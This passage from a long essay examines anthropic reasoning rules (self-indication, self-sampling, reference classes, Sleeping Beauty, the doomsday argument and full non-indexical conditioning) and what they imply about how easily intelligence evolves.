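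Simulations also change what SIA implies about p. The number of simulated observers depends on how much of the universe's matter and energy expanding civilisations have claimed. While intelligence is so rare that most of it goes unclaimed, doubling p nearly doubles the number of simulators and so the number of observers. Once civilisations have claimed almost all of it, raising p further adds almost no observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though not so rare that most of the resources go unclaimed.

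Xu's version of the limit is roughly one expanding civilisation in each region that such a civilisation could reach. Suppose that region contains N life-bearing planets and that every civilisation expands. The share of regions with at least one civilisation is then

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which is the weight that SSA gave to our bare existence in a universe of N planets. With simulations in the picture, SIA treats p much as SSA does in a finite universe.

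With the log-uniform prior used earlier, the credence under SIA that intelligence evolves on more than one life-bearing planet in a thousand was 99.9%. That credence falls to about 15% if an expanding civilisation can reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion life-bearing planets each (N = 10²⁰), and to 27% if it can claim only its own galaxy (N = 10¹¹).

The date of our arrival also loses its extra force. If simulators reproduce histories in their real proportions, the number of simulated people who see our date depends on the share of civilisations with that date, as under SSA. This is a large assumption, since simulators might prefer some histories to others. Bostrom and Chalmers both hold that most ordinary beliefs would still be true in a simulation, but that is easier to accept for beliefs about tables and chairs than for beliefs about how often intelligence evolves on planets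 outside the simulation.

So with or without simulations, SIA still rules out the possibility that only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces intelligence, because such a universe would be almost entirely unclaimed and almost empty of observers. Intelligence probably arises on a good share of planets if one accepts the late-filter version of the argument, but under the simulation version it might arise on only one in 10¹⁸. That would make re-running evolution impractical unless most of the improbability came from steps that programmers can skip.

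## Objections to self-indication, and the replies

Someone who accepts SIA becomes nearly certain, without studying any biology, that the chance of intelligence evolving isn't as low as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The main objection to SIA is that merely existing can't justify such confidence in a scientific claim.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's best-known thought experiment is set in the year 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two equally well-supported candidates, T1 and T2. Both describe a finite universe, but T1 implies 10²⁴ observers and T2 implies 10³⁶. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will refute one of the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother. He says T2 is already a trillion times as likely to be true because it implies a trillion times as many observers.

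Bostrom and Ćirković regard this as close to a refutation of SIA. But T1 and T2 differ in the size of the universe, whereas easy and hard evolution differ in how common civilisations are in a universe of a given size. A sequel they devised for another purpose is closer to the evolution case. In it, physicists in 2200 must choose between T3 and T4, which agree about the size of the cosmos. Observers are a trillion times as dense if T4 is true, but under both theories civilisations are so far apart that we would never see another one. Apart from the complication of the empty sky, this is the choice between hard and easy evolution with smaller numbers.

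This time the physicists offer a bet. They will pay the philosopher $1,000 if an experiment favours T4, and he will pay them $10,000 if it favours T3. He accepts, and the result favours T3. Because the experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them, his odds for T4 fall only from a trillion to one to a million to one, so he takes the same bet on a repeat. Bostrom and Ćirković conclude that he is making a fool of himself.

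A second independent result for T3 would bring him to even odds, but with a starting factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, he would need 167 such results in a row. If biologists had an equally reliable way to test whether human intelligence needed that much luck, a person who accepts SIA could see 166 positive results and still bet that it didn't.

Whether the philosopher is foolish depends on whether one counts possible worlds or people. If T3 and T4 start out equally likely, he loses his first bet in half of the possible worlds. But if everyone in his position makes the same bet, winners outnumber losers by a trillion to one, averaged over the two possibilities. Olum argues that if a single accepted theory implied many real universes, some a trillion times larger than others, the philosopher would be right to think that he lived in a large one. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using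 Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) also sides with the philosopher, on the grounds that if both kinds of universe are equally plausible, both exist. Bostrom's case is harder because only one of the theories is true, which again raises the question of whether people who might have existed should count in the same way as people who do.

Leslie made a similar complaint about an actual theory in astronomy. L. S. Marochnik had proposed that planets form only around stars at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, where stars orbit in step with the spiral arms. The Sun is close to that distance, which seems to support the theory. If 1% of stars are in this zone, SIA first favours the rival theory, that planets are everywhere, by 100 to 1, because it implies more observers. The Sun's position then favours Marochnik's theory by 100 to 1, so the two factors cancel. Olum accepts this result, while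 granting that it is counterintuitive. Ćirković replies that Olum can call the theory unlikely in advance only by assuming SIA, and that a theory that could easily have been refuted deserves credit for surviving the test.

Ćirković also objects that SIA favours absurd hypotheses, such as 10⁹⁹ observers in every planetary system. This objection is weaker, because people in such a system would presumably notice how many others there were. They would therefore not be in our situation, and SIA would not count them.

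### Doubting large universes in advance

Olum agrees that the philosopher is right if the two theories start with equal credence, but suggests that perhaps they shouldn't. He imagines a stranger who asks you for a dollar and promises to give you ten tomorrow. If you refuse, you presumably think the chance of being paid is less than one in ten. If the stranger promises ten million dollars and you still refuse, you must put the chance below one in ten million, so your trust has fallen at least as fast as the promise has grown. Olum suggests that credence in a theory might fall in the same way with the size of the universe it describes. T2 would then start with a trillionth of the credence of T1, SIA would multiply it by a trillion, and we would have to choose between the theories on other evidence.

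Ćirković says he would happily hand over the dollar if he had no other reason to distrust the stranger. He prefers to compare two gambling machines whose workings nobody knows, and thinks one that promises a million dollars is surely a better buy than one that promises ten.

Bostrom and Ćirković object to penalizing theories that posit larger universes. They argue that simplicity in science means avoiding needless assumptions rather than needless matter, and that cosmologists show no preference for small universes. The thought experiment also stipulates that the evidence supports the two theories equally. Their strongest reply is its sequel, in which the two theories, T3 and T4, describe universes of the same size, so a penalty on size leaves the philosopher as confident as before. The penalty would not affect the inference to easy evolution either, because the hypotheses it compares also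 describe universes of the same size.

Blocking that inference would require penalizing hypotheses for the number of observers they predict. Bostrom and Ćirković point out that this penalty would cancel SIA and so bring back the doomsday argument, which SIA was supposed to defeat. For evolution, it would mean adopting a prior extremely lopsided enough to withstand SIA's update, and nothing in biology supports such a prior.

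### Sleeping Beauty

Defenders of SIA argue that the philosopher is only applying, on a large scale, reasoning that many people accept in small cases. The standard small case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made famous. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. Beauty knows all this. The question is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

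"Halfers" answer one half, because the coin is fair and Beauty knew all along that she would wake. "Thirders" answer one third. One argument for one third, from the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and Cian Dorr, starts with a version in which the researchers wake her on both days whichever way the coin lands. On waking, she should give a quarter of her credence to each combination of coin and day. Suppose the researchers tell her a minute later if it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. If the minute passes and they tell her nothing, she can rule out that combination, and the other three are still equally likely, so her credence in heads is one third. In the original problem, she sleeps through heads-and-Tuesday instead of being told about it, and it is hard to see why that should change her credence on the other three occasions.

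To apply SIA here, one has to count observers at particular times, or "observer-moments", instead of whole people. *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022), a thesis that defends SIA, states both rules in terms of observer-moments. Beauty wakes once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails, so SIA gives heads a probability of a third. SSA gives heads a half if the reference class is all of Beauty's wakings, since every waking has the same evidence.

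Halfers face a problem when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Under SSA, her credence in heads rises to two thirds, because all her wakings are on Monday if the coin landed heads, but only half are if it landed tails. The researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and she would then be two thirds confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads.

Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, uses a more extreme case. Someone will play poker at the end of Beauty's first day. If the player is dealt ten royal flushes in a row, Beauty never wakes again. Otherwise, she wakes on infinitely many days. If Beauty is a halfer who reasons this way, then when she learns that it is the first day, she must be certain that the ten royal flushes are coming.

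Thirding leads to something like SIA because the argument for thirding works for any number of wakings. If tails meant a trillion wakings, a thirder would favour tails by a trillion to one. If we then replace the wakings with different people in identical rooms, Beauty is in the philosopher's position. A thirder could reject the last step, because Beauty exists whichever way the coin lands, whereas the philosopher might never have existed. Carlsmith thinks this difference matters less if we think of ourselves as observer-moments. On that view, someone was bound to be awake in Beauty's situation, but this particular waking might not have happened. Radford Neal's rule, full non-indexical conditioning, can also give an answer of almost exactly one third, so thirding does not commit anyone to SIA itself.

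### Existence as ordinary evidence

Adelstein argues that the philosopher isn't presumptuous, because he is only updating on evidence in the ordinary way. A universe with more people is more likely to contain him in particular, and he has learned that he exists.

Adelstein's supporting example has a googolplex of eggs (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰), of which either all or only a few million hatch into people. If you have just hatched, you can reasonably infer that they probably all hatched, since otherwise your egg would almost certainly have stayed shut. This is especially clear if everyone had a few seconds inside the egg to think about their chances. Adelstein argues that neither those few seconds nor the eggs can matter, so someone who simply exists can reason in the same way.

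The weak step is removing the eggs. The eggs all exist, there is a definite number of them, and each hatchling can point to its own. Possible people are not a set of objects like this. Commenters raise this objection on *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists*, a forum post in which Adelstein makes the same case. One complains that the reasoning requires a finite set of immaterial souls from which the people who exist are drawn.

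Suppose there is a finite number M of possible people, all equally likely to exist. Your chance of existing is 10²⁴/M if T1 is true and 10³⁶/M if T2 is true, so the likelihood ratio is a trillion whatever M is. But if there are infinitely many possible people, your chance is zero under both theories, and the ratio is undefined. A defender can reply that since the ratio is a trillion for every finite M, it should be a trillion for an infinite pool too. That seems reasonable, but it is a further assumption that doesn't follow from Bayes's rule.

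Adelstein goes further and argues that your existence is strong evidence that every possible person exists, because if only some of them did, you would very likely not be one of them. He notes that some philosophers and physicists believe in a reality that large for unrelated reasons. David Lewis, for example, held that every possible world is as real as ours. People who already find the Presumptuous Philosopher too confident will object even more to Adelstein's conclusion.

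Adelstein also points out that SIA never makes anyone confident about a future chance event because of how many people it would create. The number of people in your situation now is the same however next week's poker game turns out. But SIA does allow such confidence about the past. Suppose the universe would be infinite only if someone dealt a string of royal flushes a century ago. You should then believe that someone did. Adelstein compares this to believing that Caesar crossed the Rubicon because it explains what we now find. The evolution of intelligence is also in the past, so on this view extreme confidence about it is legitimate.

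### Accepting the conclusion

Carlsmith admits that the philosopher's confidence is an unwelcome result, but calls it a strong candidate for a "good bullet", a counterintuitive conclusion that may be worth accepting because it comes with a simple theory. He compares it to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. This follows from adding up everyone's welfare, and attempts to avoid it have often led to stranger results. Similarly, SIA gives simple answers to cases like Sleeping Beauty, and Carlsmith thinks the objections to SSA are worse than this one.

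He doesn't conclude that we should accept the philosopher's reasoning, because someone might find a theory better than both rules. That caution seems right, since SSA's faults are a reason not to reject SIA because of a single case, but they can't show that SIA is true. One commenter on Adelstein's post was tired of this style of argument, which he called "anthropical whataboutism", and thought that both rules were wrong in general.

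Adelstein and Carlsmith also argue that nobody should be certain of SIA, so the philosopher isn't justified in holding odds of a trillion to one. Suppose he starts with 90% credence in SIA and 10% in SSA. With T3 and T4, the chance that the experiment will favour T3 is about one in a million under SIA and one half under SSA. If the result favours T3, his odds move from 9 to 1 for SIA to more than 50,000 to 1 against it, and he ends up believing T3 like everyone else.

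This calculation treats SIA as a theory whose predictions can fail. It is unclear whether that makes sense, since SIA is a rule for forming credences and not a claim about the world. But the philosopher would be much less ridiculous if he reasoned this way.

### Inventing observers

Olum also discusses a crank who believes every planet has 10^(10¹⁰⁰) copies of itself on "other planes". Every reputable scientist thinks the theory is garbage. But the chance that they are all wrong is surely greater than 1 in 10^(10¹⁰⁰), so SIA makes the crank's theory almost certain. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to start with an even smaller credence in the theory, which Olum admits is hard to justify. Ćirković remarks that this would mean rejecting the theory far more confidently than we reject ghosts or the claim that the Sun goes round the Earth.

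The crank can also revise the theory to include far more observers. Writing down a much larger number takes only a few more symbols, so the claimed number of observers can grow faster than a reasonable person's doubts about the theory.

The crank's hidden observers affect the case for easy evolution only if their number per civilisation depends on how hard evolution is. If each civilisation has the same number of hidden copies either way, the copies cancel out and SIA still favours easy evolution by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But someone could propose that each civilisation has 10²⁰⁰⁰ hidden copies if evolution is hard and none if it is easy. SIA would then favour this version of hard evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, and a person could keep believing in easy evolution only if their prior credence in the proposal was below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Simulated observers are a less contrived example of the same problem,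 because their number needn't be proportional to p.

Defenders of SIA can reply that other theories have similar trouble with invented numbers. Anyone who maximises expected value faces the same difficulty when a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a small payment, and few people conclude from this that larger rewards are not better. This reply fairly defends SIA against the charge that it is uniquely defective, but anyone who wants to know how much credence to give to easy evolution still needs a principled way to dismiss the contrived hypotheses.

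### Infinitely many observers

The extreme case is an infinite universe. In an email discussion headed *Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, Bostrom (1998) wrote to Hanson that if an infinite universe is possible, SIA makes it certain. Hanson replied that one also has to give it a credence above zero. With that condition the point holds, because even if you start with only one chance in a googol that the universe contains infinitely many observers in your situation, SIA makes that possibility outweigh every finite one.

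If physicists found evidence that the universe is finite, a person certain of SIA would have to reject it, however strong it was.

This certainty also undermines SIA's conclusion about evolution. In an infinite universe with much the same conditions everywhere, a civilisation like ours appears infinitely many times even if only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces one. The infinity is no larger if intelligence evolves easily. Civilisations are separate objects scattered through space, so those that would exist if evolving intelligence were hard could be paired one to one with those that would exist if it were easy, with none left over. As Ćirković says, SIA seems to have no predictive power if the number of observers is infinite under every theory.

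SIA therefore favours easy evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in any finite universe. But it also makes us certain that the universe is infinite, and in an infinite universe it favours neither hypothesis. In the log-uniform example, the credence that intelligence evolves on more than one life-bearing planet in a thousand would stay at 0.3% instead of rising to 99.9%. SSA gave the same result for an unlimited universe.

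### Comparing densities

The usual reply is to compare the density of observers in our situation over larger and larger regions, which restores the factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. It doesn't matter whether we count civilisations per cubic light year, per star or per life-bearing planet, because stars and life-bearing planets can be just as common if intelligence is hard to evolve as if it is easy.

A rule based on density is different from SIA. Ćirković compares two finite universes. One is ten times as wide as the region we can see and has galaxies everywhere. The other is a thousand times as wide, but only a millionth of its volume has galaxies. Both have the same number of galaxies, so SIA favours neither, while the density rule favours the first by a million to one.

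The density rule is also less presumptuous about cosmology. It doesn't depend on the total size of the universe, so it favours neither T1 nor T2 if observers are equally dense under both, and it doesn't make anyone certain that the universe is infinite. It still favours T4 over T3 by a trillion to one. So someone who adopts it can avoid SIA's most embarrassing conclusions about the size of the universe and keep its conclusion about evolution.

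The density rule is hard to justify. The reason for accepting SIA was that you are more likely to exist if there are more people. That reason doesn't apply here, because a sparsely populated infinite universe has as many people as a dense one. In effect, the density rule treats Earth as a random life-bearing planet, as does the naive view that ignores selection effects.

Adelstein discusses an example of the problem in which someone who finds a blueberry learns that blueberries are probably common, but not that the universe is large. They learn that blueberries are probably common because they could have looked in the same place and found nothing, whereas we could not have looked at our own planet and found nobody on it.

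The best argument for the density rule is probably that SIA favours easy evolution by the same factor in every finite universe, however large, and it would be strange if this advantage vanished when the universe became infinite. Adelstein's argument needs a similar step if there are infinitely many possible people. But the result of such a step can depend on the order in which one counts. Suppose God creates an infinite row of identical people if a coin lands heads, and two such rows if it lands tails. If the second row is beside the first, tails gives twice as many people per mile, and the density rule favours tails by 2 to 1. If God instead spaces the same people in both rows twice as far apart, the density is the same as for heads, and the rule favours neither.

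Planets spread evenly through ordinary space are an easier case, because counting outward from any starting point gives the same ratio. Some versions of inflationary cosmology, in which space produces new regions for ever, have no such natural order, and cosmologists have not agreed on how to count in them. SSA also has to define shares of an infinite population, but the order of counting makes no difference when the evidence is only that we evolved, because every civilisation in the reference class has that evidence. Carlsmith concedes that infinities may be a somewhat worse problem for SIA than for SSA.

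One of Adelstein's replies to Grace's argument for a late filter is that an infinite universe contains the same number of people whether the filter is early or late. The same reply would remove SIA's support for easy evolution. Comparing densities of people instead of total numbers restores that support, but it also restores the argument for a late filter, which defenders of SIA might prefer to avoid.

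## Objections to self-sampling, and the replies

Unlike SIA, SSA does not make anyone certain that the universe is infinite. But it requires a reference class and does not specify how to choose one. Most of the SSA calculations so far counted evolved civilisations or their inhabitants. Someone who uses a wider or narrower class can reach a different conclusion about evolution from the same evidence.

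### Who belongs in the class

Carlsmith, in *Learning from the fact that you exist*, uses a coin toss to show the difficulty. God tosses a fair coin. If the result is heads, nine of the ten creatures he makes are chimpanzees, which live in the jungle, and the other is a person in a white room. If it is tails, all ten are people in white rooms. You wake up in a white room.

If the reference class contains only people, n/r is 1 for both heads and tails, and your credence in heads stays at one half. If it also contains the chimpanzees, n/r is 1/10 for heads and 10/10 for tails, so your credence in heads drops to 1/11. SIA gives 1/11 in either case, because it counts only the people in white rooms. Carlsmith was ready to abandon SSA at this point, though he didn't expect everyone to agree.

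In the case of evolution, the chimpanzees correspond to animals on planets where human-level intelligence never arose. Suppose 10¹² planets have animals with brains, each planet produces 10²⁸ such animals over its history, and each civilisation has 10¹¹ members. Intelligence arises on one in ten of these planets if it evolves easily, and on one in ten million if it doesn't.

If only members of civilisations count, the likelihood ratio is 1, as before, so someone who started with odds of a thousand to one against easy evolution keeps those odds.

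If the reference class includes every animal with a brain, it has about 10⁴⁰ members under both hypotheses, since people are too few to affect the total. Easy evolution gives 10²² members of civilisations and hard evolution gives 10¹⁶, so the fraction of the class that belongs to civilisations, n/r, is 10⁻¹⁸ or 10⁻²⁴. Our existence therefore favours easy evolution by a factor of a million, and someone who started at a thousand to one against it ends at a thousand to one in favour. SIA gives the same factor, because r is the same under both hypotheses and only n differs.

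The wider class has this effect only if the improbable step came after brains. If the improbable step was the first neuron, hard evolution makes animals with brains a million times rarer too, so r shrinks along with n and the ratio returns to 1. Grace found a similar pattern for the Great Filter, where SSA's results depended on which stages of development the class included. This is awkward for anyone forecasting AI, because the steps after the first brains are probably the most relevant to engineers, and whether SSA gives any evidence about them depends on whether the reference class includes animals such as mice.

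The result also depends on how many artificial minds civilisations build. If every civilisation eventually builds the same number, artificial minds make up the same share of the class under both hypotheses, and the ratio is 1. But if civilisations expand until they have used all the available resources, and even the few that hard evolution allows are enough to do this, the total number of artificial minds is about the same under both hypotheses. Our existence then favours easy evolution by a million to one again.

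| Who counts | Easy against hard evolution, if the improbable step came before brains | If it came after brains |
|---|---|---|
| Members of evolved civilisations | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| All animals with brains | 1 to 1 | 10⁶ to 1 |
| Members of civilisations and artificial minds, the same number for each civilisation | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Members of civilisations and artificial minds, the same number in total | 10⁶ to 1 | 10⁶ to 1 |
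| SIA (no class needed) | 10⁶ to 1 | 10⁶ to 1 |

It is also surprising that we are not artificial if the reference class includes artificial minds. If civilisations typically build a million minds for every person who evolves, only about one in a million members of the class is a person. Under SSA, being a person would then be evidence, by a factor of about a million, that civilisations build few or no such minds.

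Using all conscious beings as the reference class raises a similar problem. Brewer and colleagues accept that, on their own rule, being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans are a large proportion of all conscious beings. Solipsism, the view that you are the only conscious being, fits this evidence best. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* questions whether there is a "set of observers" to sample from at all.

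### Why the narrowest class fails

Counting only observers in our situation would avoid these choices. Carlsmith tests this idea with a case in which God tosses a coin and creates ten people either way. If it lands heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones. If it lands tails, all ten get red ones. You see that your jacket is red.

Before you looked, your credence in heads was one half, and you knew that a blue jacket would prove heads. A red jacket must therefore count in favour of tails. It is ten times as probable under tails, so your credence in heads should fall to 1/11. SIA gives this answer, and so does SSA if the reference class includes all ten people. But if the class includes only people who see a red jacket, n equals r in both worlds, and SSA leaves your credence at one half.

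In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom rejects the narrowest reference class for the same reason. In a large universe, everyone in that class measures the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin whether the true figure is 2.7 or 3.1, so the measurement could not show which figure is right.

The narrowest reference class, which contains only observers with exactly our evidence, would be just as damaging to the study of evolution. In a vast universe, such observers exist whether echolocation evolves on every inhabited planet or on 1% of them. The ratio of 100 to 1 from bats and dolphins would become 1 to 1, and we could also learn nothing about how easily intelligence evolves from the date of our arrival or the abilities of crows. The class therefore has to include some beings we know are not us, and it is then hard to say where it should end.

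### The doomsday argument

If the class includes people who are not yet born, SSA leads to the doomsday argument. Take the two possible totals from before, 200 billion people or 200 trillion, and suppose that you are one of the first 60 billion. That describes 30% of all people if the total is 200 billion and 0.03% if it is 200 trillion. Suppose that, from what you know about nuclear weapons and pandemics, you give the smaller total a 10% chance. Then

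posterior odds = (0.3 / 0.0003) × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 111 to 1

and your credence in the smaller total is now 99%, although you have learned nothing new about weapons or diseases.

The argument also works with more than two possible totals. In the version Brewer and colleagues accept, the likelihood of a total N is proportional to 1/N if N is at least your birth rank, and zero otherwise. Under a log-uniform prior, the chance that the total exceeds z times the number born so far is 1/z. This gives a 95% chance that fewer than 1.2 trillion people will ever live. At about 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that number in less than 9,000 years.

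Here too the result depends on the reference class. Brewer and colleagues point out that if you count the whole genus *Homo*, your birth rank is higher and the forecast is more optimistic. Adelstein notes that if our descendants become too different from us to belong to the class, the argument predicts only that there will be few more people like us, which is not the same as extinction. To block the argument completely, we would have to exclude people from the class just because they live in the future, which he finds parochial.

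SSA can also lead people to reject evidence about the past. Adelstein imagines archaeologists finding strong evidence that quadrillions of humans just like us lived in prehistoric times. A philosopher who accepts SSA tells them that their data must be wrong, since we would then be surprisingly late. With one quadrillion prehistoric humans, SSA would count against the archaeologists' hypothesis by a factor of about 17,000. So SSA has its own version of the Presumptuous Philosopher, and its defenders can't reject SIA merely because it sometimes implies that scientists are wrong.

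### A wounded deer and an untossed coin

Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* makes the problem more vivid with a story about Adam and Eve, the only people who have ever lived. They know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants, and they have a foolproof way of producing one. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve form a firm intention to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, and he waits for the deer.

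The ordinary chance that a deer will come is one in ten thousand. If it comes, Adam and Eve are the only two people there will ever be, and n/r is 1. If it doesn't, and they have two billion descendants, n/r is about one in a billion. Under SSA, the odds that the deer will come are therefore about 100,000 to 1 in favour.

The same thing happens with a fair coin that has not been tossed yet. God tells you that you are the only person he has made. He will now toss the coin and create a million more people if it lands heads, or no one else if it lands tails. You know that you are not one of the million, so under SSA you should give heads a chance of only about one in a million. Halfers face the same problem in Sleeping Beauty, with much smaller numbers.

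Bostrom denies that SSA gives Adam magical powers. An observer outside the reference class would still put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand, and if Adam tried the plan, it would almost certainly fail. Adam's intention is evidence to him that a deer will come, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain without causing it. Bostrom says that Adam is in an unusual position, like the ten prisoners in red cells who bet on blue, and that any method of reasoning from probabilities will mislead some of its users.

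He also replies that people should normally match their credence to a known chance, but only if they have no other relevant information. Adam has such information because he knows his place in the order of human births, which isn't factored into the chance of a deer appearing.

Adelstein answers that the objection is that Adam has no reason to be so confident, not that he is misled. Suppose a rule told people who feel lucky to be 90% confident that a coin will land heads. The rule would be bad because nobody in their position has reason to be that confident. Adelstein likewise sees no reason for Adam to think a future event less likely because of the number of people it would create.

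Ćirković tried to soften the objection by suggesting that such a situation is unlikely to arise, and that Adam should expect something to prevent him from carrying out his plan. Adelstein finds this no less odd, since Adam would be predicting his own behaviour from how many descendants it would give him. Bostrom himself called the advice to Adam "deeply counterintuitive", although he thought someone could consistently accept it.

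These cases depend on there being hardly any other observers, as Bostrom stipulates for Adam and Eve. If the reference class also included 10²⁰ people on other planets, two billion descendants would change its size by only one part in 50 billion. The chance of a deer appearing would stay at one in ten thousand, and the probability of heads would return to one half. Most of the doomsday argument about our species in particular would also disappear, leaving only some evidence that species like ours don't usually produce vast populations.

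SSA makes our mere existence uninformative about evolution only if the universe is big enough to contain observers whether or not intelligence evolves easily. If it contains very many observers, SSA's strange predictions about single events nearly disappear. Someone who thinks we may be alone can't use this defence. It also doesn't justify SSA as a general rule if, as Adelstein argues, a good rule has to give sensible results in any conceivable situation.

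### Changing the class when the lights come on

Bostrom's own solution was to apply SSA to observer-moments instead of whole observers, and to let different moments have different reference classes.

Bostrom returns to the machine that tosses a coin and creates either one bearded man or two in the dark. Under ordinary SSA, a man who sees that his beard is black lowers his credence that there are two men from one half to one third. Bostrom suggests putting the moments in the dark into one class and the moments when a man knows his beard is black into another. Everybody in this second class has a black beard however the coin fell, so the man's credence stays at one half. If Adam's class likewise leaves out his descendants, he should assign a probability of one in ten thousand to a deer appearing, and the doomsday argument fails too.

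This looks like a refusal to learn from evidence. Bostrom replies that the man in the light has also lost something he knew in the dark, that his present moment is one in which he doesn't know the colour of his beard. He hasn't simply gained a fact, so the usual rule for updating doesn't have to connect his beliefs in the dark to his beliefs in the light.

Adelstein objects that, on views of this kind, the evidence can raise but never lower the man's credence that there are two men. In the dark, that credence is one half. He has a 1/4 chance of finding a white beard, which would make him certain that there are two men, and a 3/4 chance of finding a black one, which would leave him at one half. On average, then, he expects his credence to be 5/8 once the lights come on, and if he can predict that, he should already have changed his mind. Bostrom can deny that the man's credences before and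 after the lights come on have to be consistent in this way, but that means giving up a principle that people rely on in ordinary reasoning.

Carlsmith's objection is that the class that rescues Adam is the narrowest one, or close to it, and that class could not learn from a red jacket. Compare two cases in which your jacket is red:

- If the coin lands heads, there is one person, in red. If it lands tails, there is one person in red and a million in blue. This case resembles Adam's, and Bostrom wants to allow a credence of one half in heads.
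- There are a million people however the coin lands. If it lands heads, all of them are in red. If it lands tails, one is in red and the rest are in blue. Bostrom agrees that you should be nearly certain of heads.

If the reference class contains only people who know that their jackets are red, your credence in heads is one half in both cases, and if it contains everyone, you are nearly certain of heads in both. To get Bostrom's answers, you would have to change the class between two almost identical cases, and it is hard to see a reason to do so other than to get those answers.

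Bostrom suspected that the choice of reference class would always be partly subjective, and compared it to the choice of a prior. Reasonable people can start with different priors and still agree once the evidence is strong enough. Bostrom's *Observation Selection Theory Applied* adds that, in general, conclusions drawn from the theory are more rigorous the less they assume about the reference class.

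The inference from echolocation does well by that test. It gives odds of 100 to 1 for every class in the table above and fails only for the narrowest class, which Bostrom had already ruled out. The conclusion that our existence is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves does much worse, because it fails if the reference class includes animals or if artificial minds fill the available space.

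Bostrom also mentions a possible principled reason to leave animals out. People might look for the rule that would give correct answers to the largest expected fraction of the observer-moments that apply it. Mice don't apply any rule about their place in the universe, so they wouldn't count, but an artificial mind that reasoned about its own existence presumably would. Bostrom saw, however, that it is hard to say when two observers are following the same rule, and that calculating the expected fraction requires credences, which the rule was supposed to supply.

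### Proportions instead of populations

Brewer and colleagues argue that the reference class problem is only apparent and arises because people count populations when they should use proportions.

In one example, Alice was born in Wales and has spent her whole life in a jail cell, without learning how many people live in any country. She wonders whether Wales has more people than the United States. If her reference class is the people of the two countries, the likelihood of her being born in Wales is the Welsh share of their combined population. If she starts by treating every share as equally probable, her Welsh birth raises her credence that Wales is the more populous country from 1/2 to 3/4.

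Suppose she widens the class to the United Kingdom and North America. The likelihood becomes the Welsh share of this larger population, which seems to be a different result. But that share is a product:

Welsh share of the total = British share of the total × Welsh share of the British

Alice's birth is evidence about both proportions on the right. If her prior credences about the two proportions are independent, she learns the same thing about the Welsh share of the British as she would if her reference class contained only the British.

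Brewer and colleagues add that the reference class has to be large enough for the question. If Alice wants to know what share of the British are Welsh, her class must include at least all the British. In an appendix, they allow for priors that are not independent by multiplying the likelihood of one proportion by the expected value of the others, given that proportion.

That correction matters for the chimpanzees. The share of the whole class in white rooms is the share who are people, multiplied by the share of people in white rooms. All the people are in white rooms however the coin landed, but people make up 1/10 of the class for heads and all of it for tails. The factor introduced by widening the class therefore depends on the coin and doesn't cancel. Writing the problem in proportions explains why one class gives 1/2 and the other 1/11, but does not show which is right.

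The evolution case works the same way. Widening the class from civilisations to all animals with brains makes the calculation depend on the share of those animals that belong to civilisations, which was 10⁻¹⁸ or 10⁻²⁴ in the example. This share is proportional to the chance that intelligence evolves on a planet with brains, which is what we are trying to estimate.

Brewer and colleagues use conscious observers as the reference class in their own analysis of the abundance of life, which agrees with SSA's. They note that the likelihood there is "not a proportion", unlike the one in the Welsh example, but think a different class would be unlikely to change the result. That is reasonable if the question is how often conscious beings evolve. But the choice of class matters a great deal if mice are conscious and the question is how often creatures like mice lead to a civilisation.

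Their requirement that the reference class be large enough for the question even seems to favour the wider class. We would have to count the animals on planets that never produced civilisations if we asked how often planets with brains do, and our existence would then favour easy evolution of intelligence by a million to one. If we asked the same about all planets with life, we would have to count bacteria, and SSA would then treat Earth as a random life-bearing planet, as the naive view does.

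Brewer and colleagues don't object in principle to reference classes like this. They say a reference class need not involve consciousness, and that one could treat a rock as a sample of rocks. The best reason for excluding mice and bacteria is that they could never have asked how they came to exist. But this is an argument about what the selection effect is, and it doesn't follow from rewriting populations as proportions.

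## Rules that are neither self-sampling nor self-indication

SSA needs a reference class because it treats you as a sample, which must be drawn from some group. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal (2006) proposed a rule that does not treat you as a sample.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

Under full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), your evidence is that someone exists with exactly your memories. You leave out indexical facts, which say which observer you are. Most memories make no difference to most questions, but Neal argues for including them all, because an irrelevant fact can't change the answer and omitting a relevant one can.

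He illustrates this with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with every number equally likely. Each subject sits in a separate room and tosses a coin three times. You get heads, tails, tails. The chance that at least one of n subjects gets this sequence is 1 − (7/8)ⁿ, which levels off as n grows. If your only evidence is that someone got it, 20 subjects become about seven times as probable as one.

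But you also know that the person who got it has your age, your taste in music and your opinions about food. Any one recruit has a tiny chance of matching all of this, so the chance that somebody does is almost exactly proportional to n. Twenty subjects are then 20 times as probable as one. You would get the same answer by reasoning that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit you.

For evolution, let N be the number of life-bearing planets and p the chance that intelligence evolves on each, as before. Let ε be the chance that an observer has exactly your memories, and count one observer per civilisation to keep the algebra simple. The chance that someone like you exists somewhere is

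1 − (1 − pε)ᴺ

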